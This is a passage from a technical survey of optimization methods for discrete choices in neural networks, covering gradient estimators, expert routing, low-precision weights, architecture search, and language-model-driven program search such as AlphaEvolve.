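The largest models in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were short puzzles or math problems with answers that are easy to check. ES should become more attractive as answers get longer, because its noise doesn't depend on the number of tokens. But scoring each copy takes more computation on longer tasks, and none of these experiments included tasks that take a model hours.

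## Choosing among discrete options inside a model

GRPO gets a useful gradient from a pass/fail reward because a language model samples its tokens from probabilities, which can change smoothly. The same idea applies to discrete choices inside a model, such as which part of a network processes a token, which value a low-precision weight takes, or which type of layer sits at each depth.

### From a switch to a slope

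Suppose a network contains one on/off switch. The loss is L(1) with the switch on and L(0) with it off. There is nothing in between, so there is no slope. But if the switch is on with probability p, the average loss is

p L(1) + (1 − p) L(0)

This is a straight line in p with slope L(1) − L(0). Unless the two losses are equal, its lowest point is at one end, so gradient descent on p leads to a definite choice.

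With n on/off switches there are 2ⁿ settings, and the average loss is the sum of each setting's loss times its probability. The slope with respect to one switch's probability of being on is the average difference that switch makes to the loss, taken over random settings of the others. Computing this slope exactly takes about a million loss evaluations for 20 switches and about 10³⁰ for 100. Gradient descent can also get stuck in a local minimum. For example, two switches might give a loss of 0 when both are on, 1 when both are off and 2 when they differ. If both are almost certainly off, turning on either one alone raises the loss, so gradient descent keeps them off.

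### Three ways to estimate the slope

The score-function estimator used in robot control and GRPO also works here. For one switch, its value is L(1)/p when the switch is on and −L(0)/(1 − p) when it is off. These values average to the correct slope. With a single switch, subtracting the right baseline from the losses removes all the noise.

A baseline can't remove all the noise when there are many switches, because the slope estimate for each switch also picks up the effects of the other switches. If each of n switches adds either 1 or 0 to the loss with equal probability, the true slope for each switch is 1, but the variance of its estimate is n − 1, even with the average loss as the baseline.

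The Gumbel-softmax relaxation, which two groups published in 2017, replaces a hard choice with a mixture. Each option i has an adjustable score θᵢ, and its probability is proportional to exp(θᵢ). Now add an independent random number Gᵢ = −ln(−ln Uᵢ) to each score, where Uᵢ is uniform between 0 and 1. The option with the highest total is then a random choice with exactly the right probabilities. Picking the highest total is still a jump, so the relaxation gives every option a share instead:

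yᵢ = exp((θᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((θⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

Backpropagation then goes through the mixture. If two options have totals of 1.0 and 0.6, the first gets a share of 0.60 at a temperature of τ = 1 and 0.98 at τ = 0.1. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) explains that a low temperature reduces the bias but raises the variance. With two options, the slope of the share at an exact tie is 1/(4τ). At τ = 0.01 this slope is 25, but it is almost zero except near the tie, so most samples contribute almost nothing to the gradient, as with the steep ramp that replaced the step function.

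The straight-through estimator makes a hard choice in the forward pass but treats it as smooth in the backward pass. For one switch, it uses the slope of the loss at the sampled value. Suppose the switch z is 1 (on) with probability p and 0 (off) otherwise, and the loss is (z − 0.45)². The loss is 0.3025 when the switch is on and 0.2025 when it is off, so the true slope of the average loss with respect to p is 0.1 and the switch should be off. The straight-through estimate is 1.1 when the switch is on and −0.9 when it is off, which averages to 2p − 0.9. This has the wrong sign whenever p is below 0.45, so gradient descent settles at p = 0.45, where the average loss is 0.2475.

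The estimate would be exact if the loss were linear between 0 and 1. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) gives approximate linearity as the condition for low bias. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, describe the error geometrically. The difference L(1) − L(0) is the area under the slope of the loss between 0 and 1, and the straight-through estimator approximates this area with a rectangle whose height is the slope at one end. ReinMax, which Liyuan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, in effect uses a trapezoid that joins the slopes at both ends. The trapezoid is exact for any quadratic loss, including the one in the example, where it gives (1.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.1.

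| Method | What it needs | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score function | The loss at hard choices | None | High, and grows with the number of choices |
| Gumbel-softmax | The loss and its slope at mixtures | Falls as the temperature falls | Rises as the temperature falls |
| Straight-through | The slope of the loss at hard choices | Depends on how curved the loss is | Low |

Many systems combine the last two, making a hard choice in the forward pass and using the Gumbel-softmax gradient in the backward pass. Lowering the temperature doesn't always remove the resulting bias, as *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) points out. Another hybrid, REBAR, uses the relaxed version to cancel much of the noise in the score-function estimator and adds a correction that keeps the result unbiased.

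To see how much the bias matters, Wang and Bui trained small networks to compress images of handwritten digits into discrete codes and reconstruct them. With eight codes of 64 options each, the training loss was 114.0 for the straight-through estimator, 103.9 for its Gumbel-softmax version and 101.1 for ReinMax. ReinMax is noisier, with a standard deviation of 7.4 in a smaller test, compared with 2.7 for the plain estimator. A version with less noise but slightly more bias lowered the loss further, but only to 100.2, so most of the gain came from reducing the bias.

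### Routing tokens to experts

A mixture-of-experts model makes discrete choices for every token. Each expert layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to k of them. This lets the model have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. OLMoE, for example, has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token, because each expert layer's router picks 8 of 64 experts.

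The router gives each expert a score and converts the scores into weights π that add up to 1. If S is the set of k experts with the highest scores, the layer's output for an input x is

y = Σ πⱼ fⱼ(x), summed over the experts j in S

*ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of a score on this output into two parts. Changing the score smoothly changes the weights of the chosen experts, and it may also abruptly change which experts are in S. Standard training accounts for only the first part, so the router can learn how heavily to use the experts it chose but gets no direct information about whether an expert it didn't choose would have done better.

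ProbMoE samples a set of k experts instead of always taking the top k. The backward pass uses the slope of each expert's exact probability of being in the set. There are 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 experts from 64. But the probability of a set is proportional to a product with one factor per expert, so a running calculation can account for every set in about 64 × 8 steps. The gradient is still approximate because the backward pass treats a hard choice as smooth.

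Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on five tasks: arithmetic, law, translation, summarizing and programming. The table gives the average scores out of 100. DenseMixer is a straight-through method that runs every expert during training.

| How the router learns | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (frozen) | 29.9 | 38.5 |
| Standard top-k training | 31.1 | 36.9 |
| DenseMixer | 33.4 | 38.9 |
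| ProbMoE | 34.6 | 41.3 |

On the Qwen model, standard training did worse than leaving the router unchanged, so the usual gradient helps little in this kind of fine-tuning. ProbMoE beat standard training by 9 points on translation but only equaled it on arithmetic. The scores for the competing methods came from the DenseMixer developers' own runs. One of those methods, SparseMixer, scored below 4 on every task, so a more elaborate estimator can do much worse than using none.

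The forward and backward passes also have to match. On arithmetic with OLMoE, ProbMoE scored 50.2%, but it scored 46.6% when it sampled experts the same way and used DenseMixer's gradient instead of its own.

In pretraining, sometimes running experts ranked just below the cutoff may matter more than a fuller gradient. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, keep the router's ranking but draw the number of experts at random for each token and layer. In their best version, the number ranges from 6 to 10 and averages 8. The top six experts always run, the seventh runs 88% of the time, the eighth 65%, the ninth 35% and the tenth 12%. After training, the model uses exactly eight.

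They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens:

| Training method | Validation loss | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the top 8 | 2.647 | 41.3 |
| DefaultMoE | 2.640 | 42.0 |
| Random noise in the scores | 2.625 | 42.1 |
| Random number of experts | 2.609 | 42.9 |

DefaultMoE uses running averages to estimate the outputs of experts that didn't run, which gives the router a gradient for every expert. It lowered the loss by much less than either method that let different experts run. Running an expert evidently works better than estimating its output, and it also trains the expert's own weights.

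Straight-through routing is also practical in very large models. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a one-trillion-parameter scientific model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that uses it. The forward pass rescales the chosen experts' weights to add up to 1, while the backward pass uses the gradients of the original weights over all the experts, so every expert's score gets an update. The paper does not show how much this method contributes. *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026) argues that many router gradients are still heuristics, and proposes an unbiased one that adds a score-function term for the choice itself.

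### Weights with only a few values

Low-precision weights save memory and computation, but rounding makes the loss flat between jumps. A weight of 2.3 rounds to 2, and still does after a small change. Training with the straight-through estimator keeps a precise copy of each weight. The forward pass uses the rounded weight, and the backward pass applies the gradient computed at that rounded value to the precise copy. Small updates accumulate in the copy until it crosses 2.5 and rounds to 3.

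Pretending that rounding has a slope of 1 works so well because each made-up slope corresponds to a form of smoothing, as Yang and Aamodt (2025) point out in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*. If we add noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 to 2.3, the result rounds to 2 in 70% of cases and to 3 in 30%, so the average is 2.3. Averaged over this noise, rounding returns its input unchanged, so its slope is exactly 1. The bias comes from the rest of the network, because the average loss over rounded weights is not the loss at the average weight.

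The bias grows as the steps between allowed values get larger. In a language model with about a billion parameters, *WinQ* (2026) measured a rounding error of 16% of the size of the weights with 4 bits per weight and 70% with 1 bit. Training with 1 or 2 bits also converged much more slowly. *StableQAT* (2026) reports that the mismatch between the real and pretended slopes does the most harm at very low precision.

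One symptom is that weights jump back and forth across a rounding boundary. *CAGE* (Tabesh, Safaryan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the loss (x − 1/2)²/2, with x rounded down to a whole number. When x is between 0 and 1, the rounded value is 0 and the straight-through slope pushes x up. Once x reaches 1, the slope pushes it back down, so x never settles. CAGE adds λ times the rounding error to the slope, which pulls each unrounded weight toward its rounded value. With λ = 1, x can settle at 0.25, where the two terms cancel.

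In pretraining runs of models with up to 800 million parameters, CAGE with 3 bits had a lower loss than the previous best method with 4 bits. When fine-tuning existing models, it roughly halved the accuracy lost to rounding.

Yang and Aamodt instead check the straight-through direction against the actual loss. They mix it with random noise, move the weights slightly forward and backward along the combined direction, and measure the loss at both points. If the straight-through direction doesn't lower the loss, the update along it shrinks or reverses. This takes two more forward passes per step, or about two-thirds more computation. After the same number of steps, accuracy was 1 to 8 percentage points higher on small vision transformers, and perplexity was 1 to 22 points lower on language models with up to 0.3 billion parameters.

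Pure zeroth-order training has no such bias, but its noise is usually a bigger handicap. In a small test by Yang and Aamodt, it needed 796 times as much computation as the combined method to reach the same loss. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (Patankar and Gowda, 2026) also found a gap for spiking networks, whose units send either a pulse or nothing. Training with a pretended slope gave 94% accuracy on handwritten digits, while 100 rounds of EGGROLL gave 79%. A limited computing budget set the number of rounds, and more might have narrowed the gap. ES is more attractive when the hardware can't run a backward pass, as on some chips built for spiking networks, or when training keeps no precise copy of the weights, as in Sarkar and colleagues' integer language model.

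### DARTS and the gap after rounding

Choosing a network's architecture is harder than choosing an expert, because a fair score for each option requires training the whole network. Early methods did this thousands of times, and one such search took about 3,150 GPU-days. In work published in 2019, Esteban Real and colleagues evolved image classifiers by repeatedly copying a good design from a population, changing one part, training the result and removing the oldest member. Evolution found good designs sooner than reinforcement learning did, and both beat random search.

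Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang cut this to a few GPU-days in 2018 with DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search. They placed every candidate operation at each position in the network and added up the outputs, weighted by adjustable shares:

output = Σ softmax(α)ᵢ oᵢ(x)

Here oᵢ is a candidate such as a convolution, a pooling step or a skip connection, which passes its input through unchanged. DARTS alternates between training the network's weights on one part of the data and adjusting the α's on another. It then keeps the operations with the largest α's and trains the resulting network from scratch.

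The search optimizes a mixture of options, but the final model has to use a discrete choice. Suppose three switches give the loss (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ − 1.2)². If each can take any value between 0 and 1, setting all three to 0.4 gives a loss of 0. Rounding those values turns every switch off, for a loss of 1.44. The best discrete setting has exactly one switch on, for a loss of 0.04. It can't be found by considering each switch separately, because the right value for each depends on the other two.

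DARTS also tended to fill its networks with skip connections, especially when the search ran for longer. A skip connection has no weights to train, so it is useful from the first step, and it helps signals and gradients pass through while the convolutions are still learning. Its share of the mixture therefore grows, but a network made mostly of skip connections can't compute much. Each adjustment of the α's in DARTS accounts for at most one weight update ahead, so the short-horizon bias that affects learning rates may add to the problem.

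In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much the gradient contributed to DARTS's results. They kept the shared network, in which all candidates use one set of weights, but picked architectures at random. Random search had an error of 2.85% on a standard image benchmark, compared with the 2.76% reported for DARTS, and did slightly better than DARTS on text prediction. Much of DARTS's apparent success therefore came from sharing weights and from a set of options in which most designs were good.

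### Which layers keep full attention

Architecture search by relaxation has returned for a narrower problem, choosing which layers of a transformer should use full attention. A standard transformer uses it in every layer. Each token attends to every earlier token, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, which takes much less computation on long texts but makes the model worse at recalling details. Hybrid models therefore keep full attention in only some layers. A 36-layer model with nine full-attention layers has about 94 million possible layouts.

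Many designers make these choices without a search. According to the survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), some designers of hybrids fix a ratio or repeating pattern before training. Others measure the layers of a trained transformer to decide which ones to replace.

In *DASH*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the DARTS relaxation to a trained 3-billion-parameter transformer. They first train a linear-attention replacement for each layer to imitate the original. Then they freeze all the weights and adjust only the shares of full, linear and short-window attention in each layer. The search objective penalizes both differences from the original model's predictions and greater use of attention. They lower the temperature from 1 to 0.1 during the search to push each layer toward a single option. Finally, they keep the strongest option in each layer and retrain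 the whole model.

Freezing the weights removes one cause of the skip-connection problem, because no option can gain an advantage by learning faster. The replacements also imitate the layers they replace, so mixing them probably changes the loss more smoothly than mixing a convolution with a skip connection. The gap after rounding remains, but lowering the temperature reduces it. In the search for the smallest attention budget, doing so cut the number of nearly tied layers from nine to four. The final score on RULER, a test of recall from long texts, rose from 68.9 to 73.2, although the second layout also used slightly more attention.

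With only full and linear attention to choose from, the RULER scores were:

| Method | 5 full layers | 9 full layers | 18 full layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 44.1 | 69.0 | 80.3 |
| Best earlier selection method | 70.8 | 86.3 | 90.6 |
| DASH | 73.0 | 86.9 | 91.1 |

Which layers keep full attention clearly matters, most of all when only a few can. Methods that build up a layout by scoring layers already achieved most of the gain over even spacing, and searching over all the layers jointly added between 0.5 and 2.2 points.

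The larger benefit is speed. One DASH search processes 12.3 million tokens and takes 20 minutes on one GPU, whereas PostNAS, the search that produced the Jet-Nemotron models, used 200 billion tokens. Chen and colleagues ran about 50 searches to get their main results, which together used less than a billion tokens.

*Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several selection methods on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with the same training before and after selection. The paper's own method, FlashMorph, gives each layer a gate between 0 and 1 that mixes full and linear attention. It adjusts all the gates together and keeps full attention in the layers with the highest gates. The recall scores below are averages over three tests and three kinds of linear attention.

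| Method | How it chooses | GPU-hours | Recall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Even spacing | 0 | 60.3 |
| KL-LS | Restores one full-attention layer at a time and retrains | 1,072 | 60.9 |
| HALO | Replaces one layer at a time and measures the damage | 15 | 63.0 |
| PostNAS | Trains a network with all the options, then searches it | 2,561 | 67.3 |
| FlashMorph | Adjusts a gate in every layer at once | 2 | 68.7 |

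The methods that score layers one at a time gave inconsistent results. HALO tied for the best score with one kind of linear attention but did worse than an evenly spaced layout with another. On a 0.6-billion-parameter model, HALO was clearly better than FlashMorph at finding facts in texts of 128,000 tokens. On commonsense questions, all the methods scored within about two points of one another, so a designer who tested only those would conclude that the layout hardly matters.

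The search objective matters for the same reason. Lan and colleagues ran FlashMorph on ordinary text and then on documents with hidden passkeys that the model had to recall. The layouts found using the passkey documents scored 2 to 3 points higher on RULER.

All these searches modify an already trained model. Designers have to make other choices, such as the number of experts, before training. For these they can use scaling laws, which are curves fitted to many small training runs to predict the results of larger ones. Chai and colleagues, for example, used published scaling laws to set the structure, learning rate and batch size of their test model. This works best for choices with a natural order, such as size, because a curve can extend to values nobody has tried.

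### When to relax, sample or enumerate

The right method depends on how many settings there are, how long each takes to score, and whether a mixture of options makes sense.

1. **Enumerate if the budget allows it.** If there are ten layouts and a small trial of each takes an hour, trying them all takes ten hours and needs no gradient estimate. Repeat the best few with different random seeds, since small differences may be luck. Look for shortcuts like ProbMoE's, which covers billions of expert sets without listing them.
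2. **Relax if the loss has a useful slope at a mixture.** Prepare the options first, freeze them if possible, and lower the temperature toward the end. If the forward pass has to use hard choices, as in expert routing and low-precision training, use a straight-through estimator.
3. **Check the estimator on a small case.** Wang and Bui used a model with few enough settings to compute the exact gradient, then compared the directions. If a straight-through estimate points the wrong way, try ReinMax or a zeroth-order correction.
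4. **Sample if only complete choices have a score.** A compiled program has a running time, but a mixture of two programs doesn't. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) makes this point about objectives defined only on discrete outputs. The score-function estimator still works on them, but it needs a good baseline and becomes noisier with every additional choice.
5. **Judge the result after rounding.** Retrain the final network and compare it with random and evenly spaced designs that had the same total computation, counting every search.

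Each of these methods chooses from a list of options that someone has to write first, so DASH can select where to put linear attention but couldn't have produced linear attention itself.

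## Searching over programs and training code

A program can express any computation, so a search over programs could in principle find a new kind of layer or training rule instead of picking one from a list. But a one-character edit can ruin a program's score, so small random changes don't show which direction is better. Changing one "<" to ">" can make a sorting program sort backwards, and deleting a bracket can stop it from running.

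Blurring has a similar problem, because no program lies halfway between one that sorts a list and one that reverses it, the way a learning rate of 0.2 lies halfway between 0.1 and 0.3. We could run both programs and average their outputs, but the result would be neither sorted nor reversed.

### Gradient descent against exact solvers

Small programs can still be put into a continuous form. Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues did this in *TerpreT* (2016) to compare gradient descent with older methods of finding a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. They replaced each unknown instruction with a set of probabilities over the possible instructions, and their interpreter passed probabilities along instead of values. For example, if an instruction is equally likely to add or multiply, the inputs 2 and 3 give 5 with probability one half and 6 with probability one half. Every step is then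 differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the probabilities until the outputs match the examples.

They gave the same problems to three solvers that handle discrete choices directly. One uses integer linear programming, and another (an SMT solver) treats the program and its examples as a logical formula to satisfy. The third, Sketch, fills in the gaps in a partly written program. The table shows how many tasks each method solved, with three tasks of each type:

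| Method | Turing machines | Logic circuits | Two kinds of low-level code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3 | 0 | 3 of 6 | 6 |
| Integer linear programming | 3 | 3 | 2 of 6 | 8 |
| SMT solver | 3 | 3 | 2 of 6 | 8 |
| Sketch | 3 | 3 | 6 of 6 | 12 |

Each solver had one run of up to four hours per task, while gradient descent had up to 2,400 runs with different settings and starting points. The SMT solver found a circuit for adding three bits in 1.9 seconds. Gradient descent failed in all 2,400 runs, and succeeded in only three when the runs were five times as long.

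A simpler problem shows why. It has a ring of on/off switches, with the first fixed at 0 and every switch required to equal its neighbors, so the only solution is all 0s. From random starting points, gradient descent always found this solution with 4 switches, found it 14% of the time with 16, and never found it with 32 or more. Careful tuning helped with up to 64 switches but not with 128. Gradient descent can get stuck with a group of neighboring switches at 1 and a switch at probability 0.5 on each border. Each border switch has a 0 on one side and a 1 on the other, so the two slopes cancel. With 64 switches there are at least 3 billion such dead ends.

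Gradient descent did better when the program had more components than it needed, such as extra gates. This fits experience with neural networks, which are usually much larger than the task requires.

Exact solvers can't design training code, though. Even Sketch took an hour and a half on the hardest task, a short program that reads an item from a list. A solver also needs the objective as a formula, and nobody can write a useful formula for the final loss of a training run. The remaining option is program search, which generates variants, runs them and builds on the best.

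### Random edits: AutoML-Zero and Lion

In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues applied the copy-and-mutate method that they had used on image classifiers to whole learning algorithms. Their system, AutoML-Zero, started from empty programs and built them up from basic mathematical operations. Random edits inserted, removed or altered instructions, and programs that learned better had more descendants. The search used no gradients, but it rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent with backpropagation. Real's team used tiny image tasks because the search had to test an enormous number of programs.

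Xiangning Chen and colleagues made the problem easier in 2023 by starting from AdamW, a good existing optimizer. After the search and some simplification by hand, they had a new optimizer called Lion. Leaving out a term that shrinks the weights, its usual form is

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

θ ← θ − η sign(c)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

where g is the gradient and m is a running average of past gradients. Every weight moves by the same amount η, whether c is 0.003 or 40. Lion stores one running average per weight where Adam stores two, which saves memory. Unlike a learned optimizer in the form of a network, Lion is short enough to read and to copy into any training program.

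### Edits from a language model

Most random edits to a long program break it, so FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues published in *Nature*, has a language model write each new version after seeing earlier ones that scored well. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve extends this idea. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines using millions of samples from a small model, while AlphaEvolve evolves files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models.

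The user supplies a working first version, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the process with a program that trains an image classifier. One cycle goes as follows:

1. Draw a parent program from a database, along with some other earlier programs for inspiration. In the example, the parent's classifier is 86.2% accurate and an earlier one is 79.6% accurate.
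2. Put the programs, their scores and the instructions into a prompt. The user can add equations or research papers.
3. Ask a language model for edits, each consisting of a piece of old code and its replacement. In the example, the model adds layers to the network and switches the optimizer from Adam to AdamW.
4. Apply the edits to a copy of the parent and run the result. Easy tests come first, so most bad programs never reach the slow ones.
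5. Record the scores. There can be several, such as accuracy and loss.
6. Store the new program and its scores in the database, and start again.

If AlphaEvolve always chose the top program as the parent, its prompts would soon fill up with near copies of that program. Its database therefore draws on two older methods for preserving variety, one that keeps the best program of each of several types and one that divides the programs into separate populations. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, proposes many programs, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally proposes better ones.

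AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method of this type, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needs 49. AlphaEvolve started with a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, and improved that program through 15 rounds of edits. Some edits added random noise. Another added a penalty that grows during the run and pushes the numbers toward whole or half values, much as lowering the temperature pushes a relaxed discrete choice toward a single option.

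### Gains in Google's own systems

Google has used AlphaEvolve to decide which machine in a data center should run a new job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule that AlphaEvolve found gives each machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. A job that would take half of each gets −3. One that would take 90% of the processor capacity and 10% of the memory gets −10.1, because it would leave behind memory that no other job could use.

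| Task | How AlphaEvolve scored candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines | Simulator with past workloads | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average |
| Dividing up matrix multiplications in Gemini's training | Running time on Google's TPU chips | 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1% |
| Attention code for a transformer in use | Running time on GPUs | 32% faster, and 15% for the steps around it |
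| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Chip area and power | Removed unnecessary bits |

The second row shows that such gains shrink at the level of a whole system. If 23% faster means 1.23 times the speed, a 1% saving in training time implies that this operation took about 5% of that time. The chip design software independently found the same circuit simplification at a later stage, which makes the circuit change less of an advance.

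A later update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. AlphaEvolve also reduced the ratio of data written to data requested in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. These are selected successes, and the update doesn't report how many attempts failed. In July 2026 Google made the system available to all its cloud customers (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

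### How much selection adds

A system like AlphaEvolve could succeed because it selects good parents, because its language model knows a lot about programming, or simply because it tries thousands of programs. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on the matrix problem with one component removed at a time. Results got clearly worse when they gave the language model the same starting program every time, used only a small model, or left background information out of the prompt. On a sphere-packing problem, building on earlier programs and including background information also helped.

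Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that selection by score matters much less than this suggests. Their simplest baseline asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. A second baseline works in rounds and shows the model some earlier programs, but it picks them at random from those that ran without errors, not by score. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 per problem:

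| Method | Matched or beat ShinkaEvolve | Matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Rounds with random parents | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| ShinkaEvolve | – | 3 of 9 |

Showing the model earlier programs helped somewhat, but choosing those programs by score gave no clear benefit. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten problems that require scheduling or routing rules. They also took one to three hours per mathematical problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many programs in parallel.

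Both sets of results can be right. AlphaEvolve's best matrix program needed 15 successive edits, and selection has more chances to help in a long chain of improvements than in a $20 search. On the sphere problem in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, while the baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of selection. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its own open-source system beat ShinkaEvolve and another system on six of nine problems at equal budgets, so the design of the search can matter too.

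The hints and problem formulation that people supply often matter more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve found the best-known packing of 26 circles in a square in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every method that Gideoni and colleagues tried also stopped at 0.3521. After the researchers themselves restated the problem so that the search covered more functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

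### Training code that improves overnight

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which applies this kind of search to the training of a small language model. An agent edits a file of training code, trains the model for five minutes, checks the loss and tries again. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which cut training time by 11% when applied together to a somewhat larger model. Critics said this was just AutoML, the automated tuning that companies had done for years. Karpathy replied that older architecture search was useless by comparison, because his agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments.

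In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested the critics' claim directly. They took 14 settings from Karpathy's training file, such as the number of layers and the learning rates, and ran each method three times, with 24 hours of training on one GPU per run. The classical methods included CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also learns which settings to change together, and TPE, which models the settings that good trials have in common. Every method started from a loss of about 0.991 bits per byte of text.

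| Method | What it can change | Best loss, average of three runs | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model | All the training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
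| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent with the same Qwen model | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

When the agent could change only the 14 settings, it did worse than random search. It stayed close to where it started, with an average step about a tenth the size of CMA-ES's. It did much better with access to the code. With Opus 4.6, the agent practically matched TPE, since the difference of 0.0002 is far smaller than the variation between runs. The comparison leaves out the language models' thinking time, but it also gives the classical methods a list of settings and sensible ranges that a person had to choose.

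Results from editing code depended heavily on the language model's ability. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters barely improved on the starting point. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small fast model, produced code that failed in about nine out of ten trials. Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest models, so the result for agents is probably out of date.

Centaur, the best method in the table, combines the two approaches. CMA-ES runs the search, but on 30% of trials a language model receives the current state of the search and can replace the proposed settings. In one case CMA-ES proposed full attention in every layer and a batch of 61 sequences. The language model switched to short-window attention, which takes less memory, and to a batch of 64, which suits the hardware, and this gave a new best result. In that run the language model made 32% of the proposals and 25% of the improvements,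 so its proposals were no better on average than those from CMA-ES, but they included changes that CMA-ES was unlikely to find. When the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model made 80% of the proposals, the loss rose to 0.9902.

The critics were therefore right that an agent offers little beyond the classical tools if it only adjusts numbers within a fixed architecture, as *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out. Its advantage has to come from making changes that no predefined list of settings includes.

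### Prompts and scaffolds

The same kind of search can improve a system without changing the model's weights. *GEPA* (2025) evolves a language model's prompt. A language model describes in words what went wrong in earlier attempts, then rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps the best prompts for each problem, not only the one with the best average score. If one prompt solves nine problems out of ten and another solves only the tenth, it keeps both, because a later version may combine their strengths.

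GEPA scored 6% higher on average than GRPO across six tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model. GRPO used 24,000 attempts, and GEPA used up to 35 times fewer, or as few as about 700. This is likely because GRPO learns from a single reward per attempt, while GEPA can use written feedback, for example that the answer was in the wrong format or that a search query was too vague. But GEPA changes the prompt, which can only bring out what the model can already do, whereas GRPO changes the weights.

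Researchers also search over scaffolds, the code that organizes several calls to a language model into one system. Gideoni and colleagues compared scaffolds for competition math problems, and every search method chose one that did worse than a simple majority vote. In a majority vote, the model answers a question several times and the most common answer is used. The searches failed because of noise: each one tested dozens of scaffolds on a small set of questions and kept the one with the highest score, which was often just lucky.

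Gideoni and colleagues needed about 60 trials of each question to measure a scaffold's accuracy to within a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The searches used three, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If 50 scaffolds are all equally good, the best score among them will be about 5 points too high on average. Retesting only the top 20% more thoroughly takes about half as much computation as testing every scaffold that way. With this change and a better rule for comparing noisy scores, plain independent sampling found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

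### Whether the search is really free of gradients

None of these searches differentiates the program's score, but the language model that proposes the edits was trained by gradient descent on a huge amount of code and text about code. Suppose an improvement requires ten particular symbols in a row, each chosen from 100 possibilities. Blind mutation would write them about once in 10²⁰ attempts. A language model that gives each correct symbol a probability of one half would write them about once in 1,000 attempts. Gradient descent thus makes useful edits much more likely before the search starts, so AlphaEvolve's success is poor evidence for what search could do without it.

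The same calculation shows the weakness of a trained proposer. If an idea is so unusual that the model gives each symbol a probability of only 1 in 100, the model is no more likely to produce it than blind mutation is. A search that uses a language model may tend to reuse ideas common in the model's training data. Still, known ideas can combine into new results. AlphaEvolve improved on the best-known construction in about 20% of more than 50 mathematical problems.

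The search can also retrain the language model that proposes programs. Novikov and colleagues cite work by Anja Surina and colleagues, who fine-tuned the model with reinforcement learning while the search was running. Successful programs then change the model's weights as well as its prompt, which makes unusual ideas more probable, but only after one of them has worked.

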